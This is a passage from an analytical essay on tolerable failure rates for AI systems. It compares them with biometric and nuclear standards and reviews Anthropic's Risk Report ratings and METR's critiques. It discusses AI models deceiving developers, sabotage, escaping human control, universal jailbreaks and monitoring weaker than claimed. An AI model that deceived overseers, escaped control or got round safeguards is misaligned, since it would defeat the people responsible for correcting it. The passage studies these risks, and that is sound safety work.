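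A developer who adopts one of these numbers has to decide what corresponds to an hour of flight. Suppose the target is 10^-9 per hour. If an hour means an hour of the whole service at ChatGPT's volume, the limit is about 10^-17 per message, or 2^-57. If it means an hour of one person's use, with 20 messages, the limit is 5 × 10^-11 per message, or 2^-34, which is about five million times higher.

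### Face recognition

Face recognition is a useful precedent because it is a trained model that already unlocks phones and bank accounts. NIST's current guidelines on digital identity allow the system to accept at most one in 10,000 random strangers as the account's owner. After five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system also checks for fake faces, it has to impose a delay or require another method. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed is about one in 2,000, but one stranger trying the same face repeatedly has a smaller chance.

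Some systems have much lower rates. Apple puts the chance that a random person can unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million. In NIST's tests, the leading face recognition algorithms can achieve a false match rate of one in a million while wrongly rejecting fewer than 1% of genuine matches between good photographs. Testers can measure such low rates because every pair of photographs is a trial, so a million photographs of different people provide about 500 billion trials, although these are not all independent. Testers can't pair up chatbot conversations to get more trials in this way.

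The average also hides differences between people. NIST reported in 2019 that false-match rates for many algorithms varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between demographic groups. Algorithms have even more trouble telling twins apart.

All these rates are for strangers who do not try to look like the owner. The 2017 version of NIST's guidelines allowed one false match in 1,000 but recommended only that systems resist at least 90% of attacks with each type of fake. An attacker with a good fake could therefore be a hundred times as likely to get in as a random stranger. In 2023, the British consumer group Which? unlocked 19 of 48 phones with a printed photograph.

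A target failure rate for a chatbot needs a second figure for how often the model refuses legitimate requests, because a model that refused every request would never help anyone build a weapon but would be useless. NIST similarly reports how often biometric systems reject the real owner, because a phone could avoid false matches by never unlocking.

### Targets for four kinds of failure

The table below applies the exposure calculation to a service with 2.5 billion requests a day. All the tolerable frequencies are assumptions, and so are the exposures for leaked passwords and help with a weapon. Making a limit ten times stricter lowers the exponent of the power of two by 3.3.

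| Failure | Exposure per year | Tolerable frequency (assumed) | Implied rate | Can present methods demonstrate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rude answer | 9 × 10^11 replies | 9 million a year | 10^-5 per reply (2^-17) | yes, for ordinary use |
| A leaked password | 4 × 10^9 agent tasks involving passwords (assumed) | 10 a year | 2.5 × 10^-9 per task (2^-29) | not by testing against attackers; possibly by controlling where data can go |
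| Help with a weapon | 1,000 serious attempts (assumed) | 1 in 100 years | 10^-5 per attempt (2^-17) | no |
| An irreversible loss of control | 1 year of operation | 1 in a million years | 10^-6 per year (2^-20) | no |

If the grader can recognise rudeness, finding no rude answers in 300,000 randomly chosen replies would be enough for 95% confidence that the model is rude in fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies. A developer could collect that many replies in minutes.

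The target failure rate for weapons is the same as for rude answers, but it is far harder to meet. Each attempt is a campaign by someone who can revise the prompt for weeks, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The attempts also depend on one another, because if one person publishes a working jailbreak, the next hundred people can use it.

It would take about 1.2 billion trials without a failure to show by testing that the password target had been met. At 8 cents per attempt, as in the email challenge, those trials would cost about $96 million, and they would cover only attacks like the ones tested. A design such as CaMeL could instead prevent leaks by rule. The remaining risk would then be mostly that someone had mislabelled the data or written a faulty policy, and one such mistake could leak many passwords.

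There is no large set of similar trials from which to estimate the probability of a loss of control. If one happens and is irreversible, nobody can count it and improve the next version. The methods for estimating rare failures need examples of failure, a known connection to less serious failures, or an understanding of the network that researchers don't yet have. Dividing a yearly limit of 10^-6 equally among all requests would give about 2^-60 per request, but this would be misleading because the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly. For example, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use, where models work on the company's research and software.

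### Should catastrophic risk have a numerical ceiling?

Koessler and colleagues think that companies should state how much risk they would accept. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which requires extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. As a risk threshold, a company might require that a model not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

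Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, mainly because a capability is only a proxy for harm. A fixed limit also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. But they consider present estimates too unreliable to determine a decision, so for now they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help choose them. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limit, because the public bears much of the risk.

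The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI with nuclear power. A nuclear operator has to give the regulator an analysis of how likely a serious accident is before running a plant. Russell argues that AI developers should have to provide similar evidence, and that the highest acceptable probability should be much lower for a disaster that threatens all of humanity than for a meltdown.

Russell is right about who should have to supply the evidence, but nuclear engineers have an easier calculation than AI developers do. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails in one of every 1,000 demands. If the two are independent, that sequence damages the core once in a million reactor-years. Engineers can measure how often pipes and pumps fail and add up the rates of many such sequences. For an AI system that might deceive its developers, nobody has a reliable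 list of sequences or the failure rate of each step.

Another proposal, from the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT, is that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists considered whether it could start a runaway fusion reaction. Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

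Even Compton's limit of one in three million, or about 2^-21.5, would be far less strict than 2^-128. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's own estimate for a highly advanced AI is about 90%. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculate the figure by an agreed method, the results will create political pressure for safety measures.

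Less extreme estimates are also far above any proposed ceiling. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times the US limit for core damage in a reactor. These estimates are opinions rather than measured rates, and a catastrophe in the survey need not threaten humanity's survival, but a small correction would not bring them below the proposed ceilings.

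The main objection to a numerical ceiling is that the estimates would give false precision. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI risks, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI could suddenly speed up its own development. Koessler and colleagues add that a ceiling may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

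The formula from Ord and colleagues supports this objection, because a calculated risk of one in a million means little if the calculation has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong. A company could still publish a range and state how much of it comes from doubt about the method. Such an estimate is not comparable to a measured failure rate, but publishing it at least lets outsiders object to it.

Companies mostly avoid numerical ceilings on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they usually rely on capability thresholds, and increasingly on marginal risk, the extra risk over a baseline. Companies choose different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare. If each company compares itself with its competitors, all of them can report a small marginal risk while total risk keeps rising. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores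 one developer 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance, because the phrase "severe public safety risks" specifies neither a probability nor an amount of harm.

### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* states its judgements in words. Of the four threats it covers, it rates the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. It uses "negligible" in the everyday sense, not the cryptographic sense of a probability that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial or falls below a bound such as 2^-128.

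For each threat, Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Assessing both avoids part of the problem with marginal risk.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a thousandfold.

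The August edition also breaks the overall judgement into claims. One is that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic, across a wide range of situations, is "very unlikely". Of the four arguments supporting this claim, two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

The combined strength of these arguments depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and would move to 15% after an "unlikely" argument alone, or to 30% after a "somewhat unlikely" one. If the four arguments use entirely separate evidence, the combined probability is about 0.6%. If they all rely on the same evidence, it could stay at 15%. The evidence probably overlaps, because one argument relies on experience with earlier Claude models and another on alignment tests, and much of what Anthropic knows about the earlier models came from such tests.

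Even 0.6% is about 2^-7.4, though this is the chance that the misalignment exists, not the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic also considers it "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. Phrases like this could mean different things to different readers. In reports by the UN's climate panel, for example, "very unlikely" covers any probability up to 10%.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

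They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a method that would rate the risk as low even if it were higher provides little evidence that it is low. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An argument that relies on the models' limited capabilities will also stop holding as the models improve.

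The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says the company's feedback did not change any conclusion.

METR has examined the risk that AI will greatly accelerate research, including research on AI itself. In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low", but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported the rating. METR had access to much more private data when it reviewed the August edition. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early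 warning threshold for automated research. Even with this access, METR could not determine whether they had crossed it, although capability thresholds are easier to assess than probabilities of catastrophe.
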